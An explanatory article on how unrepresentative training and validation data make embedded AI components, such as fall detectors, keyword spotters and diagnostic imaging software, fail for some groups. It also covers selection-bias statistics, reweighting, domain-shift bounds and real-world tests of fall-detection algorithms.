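# Unrepresentative training data in AI components built into devices

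## Models built into devices and the data behind them

An embedded AI component is a trained model that runs inside a device or its software. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights to make the function's outputs fit a collection of examples, so engineers do not write its rules by hand. The finished model turns new sensor readings into a prediction, and the rest of the device acts on it. Smartwatches, smart speakers, cars and medical scanners contain such components. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized about 1,450 medical devices with AI functions, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). These include both machines with built-in software and standalone software that hospitals run on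 images from their scanners.

Because the training examples determine the weights, a device may work well for the people and conditions in those examples and badly for others. This could affect a watch that detects falls, such as Google's Pixel Watch, which gained the feature in February 2023. If the wearer falls hard and then lies still for about 30 seconds, the watch vibrates, sounds an alarm and shows a message; after about another minute without an answer, it calls emergency services (Unadkat and Shi, 2023, *Google Pixel Watch can now detect when you fall*).

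A voice-triggered device contains a keyword spotter, a small model that runs all the time and detects a few set words. *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile* (Hutiri, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes how one works. The device samples the microphone signal, typically 8,000 or 16,000 times a second, and cuts it into short overlapping frames. It converts each frame into a row of numbers that measure the energy in different frequency bands. A neural network uses these rows to pick a word from a fixed list. Some products for emergency response and elderly care rely on such a model to detect the phrase "call help".

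Diagnostic imaging software analyzes a scan or photograph and marks or grades possible disease, such as diabetic damage to the retina.

The target population of a device is the full range of people, places and conditions it is meant to work with. For imaging software, this includes patients with mild and severe disease and the scanners used to image them. In *Avoiding algorithmic bias* (2023), Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tells developers to check whether their data cover the full range of users and settings and include enough marginal cases. How well a dataset reflects the target population is called its representativeness, a term with several competing definitions.

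### From recorded falls to a watch

The maker of a fall detector needs recordings of falls and of everything that resembles a fall. Real falls are hard to record. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that capturing 100 of them takes about 100,000 days of monitoring, or roughly 300 person-years. Much research therefore relies on falls that young, healthy volunteers act out in a laboratory. One public collection, FallAllD, holds 35 types of simulated fall and 44 everyday activities from 15 participants. FARSEEING, a collection of clinically verified real falls, has 208 falls from 92 people with an average age of 76.

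Google assembled its own data, partly through university laboratories that put people into harnesses and made them lose their balance. The company also spent several years recording people who were not falling, product manager Paras Unadkat told Hagen in *Q&A*, an interview for the news site MobiHealthNews. Because a crash pad softens the impact, a fall in a laboratory does not look like one on a staircase. To make up for this, another Google team analyzed videos of real falls, and the developers simulated the physics of falls for different limb lengths, body types and landing surfaces, as Cormie (2023) recounts in *How Google Pixel Watch knows when you fall*.

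The next step is labelling, in which someone attaches to each example its ground truth, the correct answer against which predictions are later judged. Aderinola and colleagues based their labels on an annotation marking the moment of impact. They labelled the three seconds of motion starting one second before impact as a fall. They took non-falls from the rest of each recording, but kept only segments in which acceleration peaked above 1.4 g (1.4 times the pull of gravity). This rule is reasonable, but it keeps walking and turning and discards gentler movement, so the model trains on hardly any stillness.

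The training set is the collection of labelled examples from which the model learns. In this experiment, each example consists of 300 acceleration values and a label, fall or no fall. During training, the program adjusts the model's weights until it gives high scores to falls and low scores to the rest. Non-falls vastly outnumber falls, so the researchers repeated fall examples at random until the two classes were equal. This repetition added no new people to the data. The device raises the alarm when a score is above the decision threshold.

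Developers need to test a model on examples that were not used to train it. Aderinola and colleagues divided their data by person, so that no participant's movements appeared in both the training and test sets. Google hired stunt performers in Los Angeles for a week and had them fall in many ways while wearing the watch. Several hundred other people then wore it for over a year, doing burpees, jumping and swimming, to test whether it raised false alarms.

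The year-long trial checked for unnecessary emergency calls, while much of the evidence about missed falls came from professionals who know how to fall. Google's posts about the feature don't give the ages of the volunteers, performers or testers, so it is unclear how many frail older people, for whom a long time on the floor is most dangerous, were included in the training or the tests.

Engineers often have to shrink a model before installing it in a device, because memory, computing power and battery life are limited. They can remove weights (pruning) or store them less precisely (quantization). This compression usually reduces accuracy slightly, and the loss may be greater for some groups than for others. If the installed model is what the FDA calls locked, its weights do not change with use, so any gap in its training remains until the maker sends an update.

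Google can collect more data at that point from wearers who agree to share it. But Unadkat and Shi say the sharing setting covers the motion data "of events detected as falls", so it does not collect data on falls that the watch missed.

### Who decides what the data contain

People outside the company that makes the device take many of these decisions, and they take them at nearly every step before compression.

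Laboratories choose their volunteers, and hospitals supply scans of whoever came in. Data for voice devices can go through many steps between collection and the manufacturer. Google Speech Commands, a widely available dataset, holds 104,541 recordings of 35 words by volunteers. When Hutiri and colleagues had crowd workers label the voices as male or female, female speakers made up 30% of the training data. A manufacturer that uses the dataset also adopts that proportion unless it corrects for it. The Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus consists of single words cut from Mozilla Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection of recordings of people reading aloud, so its contents depend on who volunteered for Mozilla and which words the compilers kept.

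Outsiders also label the data, with clinicians labelling medical images and crowd workers labelling the voice recordings discussed above. A dataset's publisher may even choose the test data in advance. Google Speech Commands, for example, comes already split into training and test sets, and Hutiri and colleagues used that split unchanged.

A company that lacks data or computing power can also start from a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on other data, and continue training it on a smaller dataset of its own. Aderinola and colleagues did this with Mantis, a general model for signals that vary over time. A device maker that does this controls only the last portion of the training data, and may have no record of whose data was used earlier.

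The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that medical device manufacturers name the clinical sites their data came from, give the period of collection and justify the use of any existing database. The recommendations are not binding, and they were still in draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing them a priority for the coming year, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

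### Two meanings of "validation"

The word "validation" causes confusion because engineers and regulators use it for different steps. In machine learning, developers commonly divide their data into three parts. They fit the model's weights on the training set, use a "validation set" to choose between versions of the model, and keep a "test set" for the final assessment. In medicine, validating a model has long meant testing the finished product without changing it.

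Walston, Seki and colleagues (2024), in *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine*, trace the confusion over data set names through well-known papers. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues published a model for diabetic eye disease in a medical journal and called their final test data the "validation set". Researchers who later reproduced the work called that data the "test set", and used "validation set" for what the original paper had called the "tuning set". Someone who matched the two papers' results by label alone would compare final test results from the first with tuning results from the second.

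Legal definitions of validation also differ. In the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, validation data are used both to evaluate a trained system and to tune it, while "testing data" are used for an independent evaluation. In its draft, the FDA instead tells manufacturers not to use the word "validation" for tuning. It follows the definition then in US device regulations, under which validation is objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of its intended use. From here on, "validation set" means the held-out examples on which a maker judges the model before release, which is closer to the FDA's usage.

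### How a validation set can hide a failure

Skewed data can do harm in both the training set and the validation set. If the training set includes too few people from a group, the model may work worse for that group, and adding more of them may reduce the device's errors. If the validation set includes too few, the maker is less likely to notice that the model works worse for them. Adding more people to the validation set makes such problems easier to detect but does not change the model's predictions.

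Suppose that a group makes up 10% of a device's users and 1% of its validation set. The device errs on 20% of this group's cases and on 3% of everyone else's, and all users bring it about equally many cases. With *s* as the group's share of the cases, the overall error rate is

*s* × 20% + (1 − *s*) × 3%.

For 10,000 cases this gives the following counts.

| | Errors in the group | Errors among everyone else | Overall error rate |
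|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set (group is 1%) | 20 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 3.2% |
| In use (group is 10%) | 200 of 1,000 | 270 of 9,000 | 4.7% |

The maker measures an error rate of 3.2%, but users get 4.7%. The difference, about 1.5 percentage points, is the product of two gaps. The group's share is 9 points higher in use than in the validation set, and its error rate is 17 points higher than everyone else's. The difference looks small, and a maker might accept it as ordinary imprecision.

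Neither overall figure shows the group's 20% error rate. A validation set with the correct share of cases from the group, one tenth, would give an error rate of 4.7%, which is correct as an average but useless to someone in the group. The problem shows up in subgroup performance, the accuracy or error rate for one group alone, but only if there are enough cases from that group. If only ten of 1,000 validation cases came from the group and errors were independent, the device would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of getting all ten right.

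Unrepresentative training data and unrepresentative test data tend to occur together, because developers often split one pool of data at random. Walston and colleagues point out that a validation set made this way has demographics very similar to the training set's. In Google Speech Commands, for example, female speakers make up 30% of the training set and 29% of the final test set. Hutiri and colleagues balanced the training set by drawing equally on male and female speakers, but female speakers still made up 29% of the test set.

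Validation can miss a model's reliance on accidental clues in the same way. The FDA gives the example of skin photographs in which a ruler appears next to melanomas. If photographs of harmless moles have no ruler, the model can learn to associate the ruler with the disease, and this mistake will raise its score on validation pictures from the same clinic. The agency therefore says that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. This is good advice but only a partial safeguard, since a second hospital may be missing the same kinds of patients as the first.

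### Other causes of the same failure

A 20% error rate in one group can come from wrong labels as well as from data that left the group out. If clinicians overlook a disease more often in one group of patients, a training set with plenty of those patients will wrongly record many of them as healthy, and the model will reproduce the error. If similar clinicians also label the validation data, the model will score well on that group, so measuring its error rate separately won't reveal the problem. The FDA asks manufacturers how many clinicians judged the images, what qualifications they had, and how much their judgments varied. Labels are less of a problem in keyword spotting. Hutiri and colleagues treat them as exactly known because there is no dispute over which word was spoken.

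Sensors can also work worse for some people than for others. Many voice devices sample sound only 8,000 times a second because of their hardware, and a recording at that rate preserves nothing above 4,000 hertz. If the sounds that distinguish two words in some people's speech are higher than that, the model never receives them, and more recordings through the same microphone won't restore them. The barometer in the Pixel Watch, which registers changes in height, shows a smaller change when someone slides from a wheelchair to the floor than when someone falls from standing.

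Finally, conditions may change after release, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts seeing a different mix of patients. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms calls this data drift, but also applies the term to differences between development data and clinical data that come from differing medical practices. The distinction matters because a better validation set could have exposed a gap that existed at release, but could not have included data from a scanner that did not yet exist.

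All of these faults can occur together. A voice-triggered alarm might be trained on few, carelessly labelled recordings of older speakers and have a microphone that cuts off part of their speech. A year later, its maker might start selling it in a region with a different accent. Recording more older speakers would fix only the shortage of examples, and the error rate might barely fall until the maker changed the microphone.

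## The statistics of selection and missing groups

In the earlier example, a group made up 10% of a device's users but 1% of its validation set, and the maker could have found the mismatch by counting people. But counting works only for recorded traits. A dataset can contain the right numbers of men, women and older people and still leave out many of the users for whom the device fails, because some unrecorded trait kept them out. Survey statisticians have long worked on this problem, since people who answer a survey often differ from those who don't. Much of their theory applies directly to validation sets.

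### The error of a sample average

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of an average taken over part of a population. Each person in the population has a value *G* and an indicator *R*. *G* could, for example, be 1 if the device errs on that person's recording and 0 otherwise. *R* is 1 if the person is in the dataset and 0 otherwise, so its average, *f*, is the fraction of the population in the dataset.

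The average of *G* in the dataset is the population average of *R* × *G*, divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. A covariance equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). The result is

dataset average − population average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of *G* in the population. The formula holds however people came to be in the dataset, because it only rearranges the definition of the error. It does require the recorded values to be correct.

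Suppose a voice-controlled device has 10 million users and its maker validates it on 100,000 recordings, one per person. Then *f* is 0.01 and the middle factor is about 9.95. If the device errs on 5% of users, σ is √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.218. Suppose those users are also slightly less likely to be in the dataset, so that ρ is −0.01. The error of the average is then −0.01 × 9.95 × 0.218, or about −0.022, so the maker measures an error rate of 2.8% when the true rate is 5%.

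To express how much information such a dataset holds, Meng calculates an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people whose average would typically be equally far off. It is approximately

*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/ρ² = (0.01/0.99) × 10,000 ≈ 101.

The 100,000 recordings therefore estimate the error rate about as accurately as 101 random ones would. If the maker treats them as a random sample, it will calculate a 95% margin of error of only 0.1 percentage points, for a range of 2.7% to 2.9%.

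A correlation of 0.01 is larger than it looks, although it would be considered negligible in most research. When 1% of users are in the dataset, ρ cannot go below about −0.023 in this example, even if the dataset contains nobody on whom the device errs. A value of −0.01 means that the dataset includes 0.57% of the users on whom the device errs, compared with 1.02% of the others. A recruitment process could easily favor one kind of user by that much.

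Collecting more data through the same channels makes the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate, an effect Meng sums up as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the maker gathers another 100,000 recordings this way, users with errors will still be a little over half as likely as others to enter the dataset. The measured error rate will stay at 2.8% and the effective sample size at 101, while the margin of error will shrink from 0.10 to 0.07 points.

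Random selection avoids the problem because it makes ρ tiny, typically around 1/√*N* for a population of *N* people, or about 0.0003 for 10 million users. Under other forms of selection, ρ doesn't necessarily shrink as the population grows. If ρ stays fixed, the error relative to that expected from a random sample of the same size grows in proportion to √*N*. Meng calls this the law of large populations. In the example, the maker's figure is about 32 standard errors from the truth.

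The maker cannot calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has the same value of *R*. The calculation also needs outside information about the population average, which could come from a small random sample of users. If that isn't available, Meng suggests using a plausible value of ρ from a similar dataset for which the true average later became known.

### Polls and election results

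Elections are useful for studying ρ because survey results can be checked against the vote count. Meng estimated from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would predict Trump's share of the vote no better than a random sample of about 400.

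*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis for 2024 with the same survey program, which interviewed 60,000 adults. The polling company had chosen respondents to resemble the US adult population in traits such as gender and race, but this matching did not remove the selection. The survey underestimated Trump's share in every state, with a typical error of 13 percentage points, compared with 5 for Kamala Harris. The average ρ for Trump was −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 after adjustment for who voted.

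Meng's formula is an identity, so election data can't refute it, but Chooi could test whether ρ is stable enough to be useful. If ρ is the same in every state, a state's error relative to that of a random sample should grow with the square root of its electorate. The polling errors for Trump followed that pattern closely among all respondents and among likely voters, but not among people confirmed to have voted. This is decent evidence that ρ is stable, though the exception for confirmed voters is important.

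Chooi puts the effective sample size at between 12 and 22 in every state. In Texas, 4,222 respondents were equivalent to about 19 random ones, and in Wyoming, 88 were equivalent to about 17. The figures for the five largest and five smallest states all match what the formula gives for a single correlation of −0.0044, so they are less independent than they seem and mostly reflect the fraction of voters surveyed in each state.

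Chooi then corrected the 2024 estimates using the average ρ from 2016, without any 2024 results. The typical error for Trump fell from 13 points to 5. Chooi cautions that this probably worked because ρ was similar in the two years. A device maker could try the same with ρ from an earlier product, but that value could be useless if the maker has changed how it recruits people.

### The dispute over the identity

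Some survey researchers have criticized Meng's formula. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook ran a survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week in the United States. Bradley and colleagues applied the formula to the survey's estimates of vaccination and concluded that a week of responses held no more usable information than a random sample of 20 people. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination but dispute the broader conclusion.

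Their first objection is that the formula applies only to estimating a population average. The survey was meant to detect changes over time and differences between places, and a steady bias largely cancels out of such comparisons. They used a simulation to find how many random respondents it would take to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. Twenty people could not rank 50 states at all, and matching the survey took nearly 4,000 for March 27, 2021, close to the survey's worst date, and at least 15,000 in the summer.

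Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found the same contrast using official vaccination counts. The survey's median effective sample size was 15 for the US vaccination rate and 10,113 for the weekly change in that rate. In India the figures were 2 and 1,922.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also object to reading ρ as a measure of data quality, because ρ depends on how common the outcome is as well as on who responds. They modeled a population in which half the people are less willing to be vaccinated and less likely to answer surveys. As vaccination spreads in the model, ρ rises, although nobody's chance of responding changes.

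Their most serious objection concerns measurement error. Suppose half of a population is vaccinated, and an intimidating interviewer gets everyone in a random sample to say they are. Calculating ρ from the survey's total error would then suggest severe selection where there was none. Now suppose only vaccinated people respond, and half of them misread the question. The survey would correctly estimate 50%, so the calculated ρ would be zero despite extreme selection. Meng had already restricted the formula to trustworthy values, but that is a demanding condition for a real survey. Measurement error also affects the election figures, because a Trump voter who answers the survey but hides their choice is counted as selection.

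The first objection has limited force for embedded AI components, because a validation error rate is a population average and the formula applies to it exactly. Measurement error matters more. If clinicians have mislabelled some of the scans, the difference between the measured and true error rates combines selection with labelling mistakes, and calculating ρ cannot separate the two. A skewed validation set may still be useful for comparing two versions of a model, just as the survey was useful for tracking trends, but the comparison is misleading if the new version is better for the people in the set and worse for those outside it.

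The formula does not fully describe training. A training program reduces the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are, over the training set. The formula applies to that average for one fixed setting of the model's weights. But the program chooses among a vast number of settings, each with its own ρ, and the formula can't be used to predict how well the chosen one will work for a given group. Meng's paper deals only with population averages and leaves individual predictions, which it calls the harder problem, to a sequel. Finding out how a group's error falls as its examples increase requires experiments, which a later section covers.

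### Data missing at random and not at random

Whether a maker can correct for selection depends on why the data are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the standard classification in 1976, describing missing data by the probability that a value is recorded. Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, write this probability as Pr(*R* = 1 | *Y*obs, *Y*mis), where *Y*obs is the observed data and *Y*mis is the missing data.

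In the simplest case, the probability that a record is missing doesn't depend on any of its values, observed or unobserved. For example, a hospital's storage system might lose every hundredth scan regardless of the patient. The remaining scans are then a smaller random sample, and nothing needs correcting. Craiu and colleagues call this case very rare in practice.

Data are "missing at random" if the probability that a value is missing depends only on things the researchers have observed. Despite the misleading name, the gaps can be large and systematic. For example, a hospital's research archive might keep fewer scans of older patients. If the hospital knows every patient's age, and the archived scans are typical of patients of the same age, the developer can correct the imbalance by adjusting for age.

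If the probability that a value is missing depends on the value itself, the data are "missing not at random", or non-ignorable. This would happen if patients with the most severe disease were too ill for the research scan and no other record showed how ill they were. Among patients of the same age, those with archived scans would then have milder disease than those without, and adjusting for age would not correct for this.

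A developer cannot tell from the archived scans alone which of these cases applies, because the evidence that would distinguish them is in the missing scans. One who assumes that the data are missing at random is relying on knowledge of how the hospital works, or on follow-up with some of the missing patients.

Some cases are in the dataset but have no ground-truth label. If doctors biopsy only moles that look suspicious, for example, moles that every doctor dismisses never get a confirmed diagnosis. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that corrections for selection usually assume that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled, an assumption that is rarely reasonable when people use their judgment to decide which cases to label.

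### Associations that selection creates

Selection can shift an average, and it can also create a relationship between two traits that are unrelated in the population. A model trained on the selected data will learn that relationship. Joseph Berkson described this effect in hospital patients in 1946.

*Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) illustrates selection bias with an invented example in which gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated. Among 10,000 patients of a medical center, arthritis is equally common in people with and without gout, a risk ratio of 1.0. To save time, some students study only the 1,427 patients seen at the center's rheumatology clinic and get a risk ratio of 0.11, as if gout protected people from arthritis.

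In a simple example, 10% of 10,000 people have condition A and 10% have condition B, independently of A. A clinic sees everyone with either condition and 5% of the people with neither.

| | In the population | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 100 | 100 |
| A only | 900 | 900 |
| B only | 900 | 900 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 405 |
| Share with B, among people with A | 10% | 10% |
| Share with B, among people without A | 10% | 69% |

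The clinic's patients with A are typical, but the comparison group is distorted because a patient without A is probably there for B. A diagnostic model trained on these records would learn to treat A as strong evidence against B. As with the ruler in the skin photographs, the mistake would improve the model's score on a validation set from the same clinic. If a family doctor used the software, its estimates would be right for patients with A, but it would put the chance of B at 69% for patients without A, when the true figure is 10%.

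Some selection is less harmful. Kundu, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data*, express the distortion as a ratio. For patients with features *Z*, let

*r*(*Z*) = Pr(recorded | disease, *Z*) / Pr(recorded | no disease, *Z*).

In the recorded data, the odds of disease are the true odds multiplied by *r*(*Z*). If *r* is the same for all patients, the model's estimates of the odds will all be too high or too low by the same factor. The model will still rank patients correctly, and moving the decision threshold can compensate for the error. If *r* varies with *Z*, the model learns a false effect of *Z*. In the table, *r* is 1 for people with A and 20 for people without it.

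Weiskopf and colleagues warn that no adjustment can repair this kind of selection once it is part of a study's design. Kundu and colleagues are more hopeful, but their remedies need an outside survey that sampled the target population with known probabilities. From such a survey, an analyst could learn that the clinic saw one in 20 of the people with neither condition, and count each of those patients 20 times.

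### Reweighting

Reweighting means counting some examples more than others. The example weights are separate from the weights inside the model. Usually, if a group makes up a share *q* of use and a share *p* of the data, each of its examples gets the weight *q*/*p*. The group's share of the weighted total is then *p* × *q*/*p* = *q*, the same as its share of use.

For a group with 10% of users and 1% of the data, the weight is 10. Everyone else gets 90%/99%, or about 0.91. Applied to the validation set of 10,000 cases described earlier, in which the device made 20 errors in the group and 297 among everyone else, the weighted error rate is

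(20 × 10 + 297 × 0.91) / 10,000 = 4.7%.

This equals the rate in use, which the unweighted figure of 3.2% had understated.

The correction reduces precision because the result now depends heavily on 100 people. A common formula for the remaining effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 10,000²/18,182, or about 5,500. Unlike Meng's effective sample size, this number accounts only for random error, not any remaining bias. The table applies the same formula to smaller shares of the data.

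| Group's examples among 10,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 100 | 925 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99 |
| 0 | undefined | none |

The formula assumes that results vary equally in all groups, so here it overstates the precision of the maker's weighted error rate. Errors are more common, and therefore more variable, in the group with the large weight, so the weighted error rate is only about as precise as one from 2,400 random cases. Reweighting also doesn't make the estimate of the group's own error rate more precise. With 20 errors in 100 cases, its standard error is four percentage points, whatever weight the cases get.

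In the last row, the weight would be 10% divided by zero. Reweighting cannot add a missing population to the dataset because there are no examples to count more heavily. Software that calculates weights from the groups present in the data may give no warning of this. It will balance those groups and produce an error rate that covers only the 90% of users they represent.

A maker also needs to know each group's share of use, and that information has to come from outside the dataset. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) notes that large amounts of unlabelled data often suffice. For a voice device, these could be untranscribed recordings from ordinary use. But the accuracy of the weights depends on the traits used to calculate them, and *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) cautions that selection is often far too complex for anyone to derive the right weights.

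Yang and colleagues report that 84% of respondents to the pandemic survey in India were men, compared with 52% of the adult population, and that weighting lowered the share only to 66%. The weights did not take education into account, and after weighting, 74% of respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of adults in the census.

Reweighting also assumes that the recorded members of a group resemble the absent ones. If the 100 people in the example are all young and healthy members of a group that is mostly old and frail, the calculation counts each of these unusual people ten times. Meng adds that when analysts have to estimate each person's chance of being recorded, a small error in a very low chance produces an enormous weight, which can dominate the result. Trimming the largest weights reduces this problem but brings back some of the bias.

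### Reweighting during training

Developers use the same weights in training, multiplying each example's contribution to the loss by its weight. This works well for a simple model that cannot fit all its examples, because the weights influence how it trades errors on some examples against errors on others. A large neural network can often fit every training example, and then it does not face this trade-off.

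Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how giving some training examples more weight affects a neural network. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as much as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

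The likely explanation comes from simpler models. When a linear model can separate two classes perfectly, prolonged training moves its boundary to the position farthest from the nearest examples on each side. That position depends on where the examples lie, so repeating or reweighting them does not change it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect along these lines.

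Byrd and Lipton found exceptions in which part of the effect of reweighting survived. These involved L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights inside the model, and batch normalization, which rescales signals between layers. Removing examples from one class clearly changed the network's predictions, and reweighting did not undo that change. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) still describes the preserved effect as partial and dependent on settings unrelated to the example weights. It also covers methods that adjust the weights during training.

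The experiments give device makers reason to be cautious about reweighting, but they do not show that it is useless. Byrd and Lipton weighted classes such as cats and dogs, and did not test groups of people within a class. They also trained for an unusually long time. Under the most extreme weights, a language model's predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas developers typically stop after three or four. Many embedded models are also small and may be unable to fit all their examples, so weighting could have a more lasting effect on a keyword spotter than on a large imaging network. Aderinola and colleagues used a form of reweighting for their fall detector, repeating fall examples until the classes were equal. A developer who uses reweighting has to check each group's error rate after training, because the weights do not guarantee the intended result.

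### A bound for people outside the training data

For a group with no training examples, theory can still set a limit on how badly a model will do, under certain conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. They call the population that supplied the training data the source and the one where the model will operate the target. Here the target can be the missing population. For any model *h* in the family of models under consideration, with error rate ε,

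ε(*h*, target) ≤ ε(*h*, source) + ½ *d*(source, target) + λ.

The model's error rate on the missing group is at most its error rate on the people in the data, plus a term for how much the two groups' inputs differ, plus a term for how poorly even the best single model would serve both groups.

Two models in the family may disagree more often on source inputs than on target inputs, or less often. The term *d* is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of models. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error rates that any single model in the family achieves, and *h*\* is the model that achieves it.

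The bound follows from combining three inequalities. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two models' predictions differ on target inputs. By the definition of *d*, that rate is at most the rate at which they differ on source inputs plus ½ *d*. The rate on source inputs is at most the sum of the two models' source errors.

A maker can measure the first term on labelled data it already has. The second requires recordings from the missing group but no labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximate such distances by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does little better than guessing, the inputs are similar in the ways this family of models can detect. With limited samples, the bound also needs an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

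The maker cannot estimate λ without labelled data from the missing group, because λ includes an error rate on that group. Researchers usually assume λ is small, which is reasonable if the same input has the same correct answer in both populations. But the correct answer can differ. Suppose a fall detector relies heavily on its barometer. For a walking person, a small drop in height followed by stillness nearly always means sitting down. For a wheelchair user, the same readings may mean a slide to the floor. No model that uses only those readings can classify both events correctly, so λ is large. Unlabelled recordings from wheelchair users would not reveal this, because their readings could look just like those in the training set.

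Even if λ is known, the bound may be too loose to be useful. If the source error is 3%, ½ *d* is 0.10 and λ is 0.02, the error on the missing group is at most 15% but could be much lower. If the group's inputs look entirely different from those in the data, *d* reaches its maximum of 2, so the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information. If the maker has no recordings from the group, it cannot estimate *d*.

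A few labelled examples from the missing group help considerably. Ben-David and colleagues analyzed training that minimizes α × (target error) + (1 − α) × (source error), where α is the weight given to the few target examples. The gap between this mixed error and the true target error is at most (1 − α)(½ *d* + λ). A higher α therefore reduces the effect of the unknown λ, but it makes the model depend more on a handful of examples. The best α depends on how different the populations are and how many examples each supplies. In tests on sentiment classification, well-chosen intermediate values did better than using only source data, only target data, or weighting every example equally.

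## How device datasets are collected and whom they leave out

Meng's ρ sums up in one number everything that makes some people more likely than others to enter a dataset. To reduce it, a maker has to find where the selection happens. Researchers choose where to recruit and whom to invite, some people decline, sensors miss some events, and analysts discard some recordings and cannot label others. Small losses compound. If members of a group are 90% as likely as everyone else to pass each of seven steps, they are only 48% as likely to end up in the dataset (0.9^7).

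### Fall detectors developed on acted falls

Fall detection is a well-documented case because researchers eventually tested the detectors on real falls. About 30% of people over 65 fall at least once a year, but hardly ever while wearing a research sensor, so developers asked healthy volunteers to fall on purpose. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) describes how several teams did this. One recorded two martial arts students, another had three middle-aged people fall onto a mattress, and a third had ten young people fall onto crash mats.

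Fall detectors did very well in such tests. *Challenges, issues and trends in fall detection systems* lists one that caught 98.6% of the falls when its developers tested it on eight people aged 19 to 28.

Bagalà and colleagues ran 13 published algorithms on real falls. All 13 use an accelerometer worn at the waist or on the trunk, and combine its three readings into the total acceleration, √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²). The total is 1 g when someone stands still, drops as they fall and jumps when they hit the floor. The simplest algorithms raise an alarm whenever the total crosses a threshold. Others require a sequence, such as a drop below 0.6 g, an impact within the next second and then a lying posture. Several infer posture from the vertical reading two seconds after the impact. They count a reading below 0.5 g as lying down, which corresponds to a trunk tilted more than 60 degrees from upright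 (cos 60° = 0.5).

Engineers wrote these fall-detection rules by hand and fitted only the thresholds to data, so the algorithms are much simpler than a trained model. But most of the thresholds came from acted falls, and a model trained on the same falls would learn all its weights from them.

To capture real falls, the researchers recorded people who fall very often. Nine patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease related to Parkinson's that severely impairs balance, supplied 30 of the 32 falls. Their average age was 66, and they wore the sensor on a belt at the lower back.

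On average, the 13 algorithms detected 57% of the falls. This average is inflated because, for two of the algorithms, the researchers followed the original developers' advice and set the threshold by looking at the test falls, so both detected every fall. Without those two, the average is (13 × 57 − 2 × 100)/11, or about 49%.

The two algorithms also raised many false alarms. One originally had an impact threshold of 3.52 g, but the weakest of the real falls peaked at 1.79 g. With the threshold lowered to that value, the algorithm misclassified about 81% of active minutes as falls. It raised between 22 and 85 false alarms per patient in one-day recordings from three patients.

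The algorithm with the best balance between missed falls and false alarms had achieved perfect scores in its developers' tests with young volunteers.

| | Developers' tests | Patients' recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Falls detected | 100% | 83% (24 of 29) |
| Other activity correctly ignored | 100% | 97% |
| False alarms per day | 0.6 | about 5 |

The algorithm scored 97% for ignoring other activity, but falls are so rare that most of its alarms were false. It signaled a fall in 63 of the one-minute segments, and only 24 of those contained one.

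The fall detector mainly missed falls with a gentle impact, such as falls onto a bed or sofa or against a wall. Algorithms that checked posture also missed people who landed on their knees or buttocks, or who fell against a table or a walker and never lay flat. Volunteers who drop onto a mat in an open room produce few falls like these. Adding conditions to an algorithm often made it miss more falls, because a real fall then had to resemble an acted one in more ways to set off the alarm.

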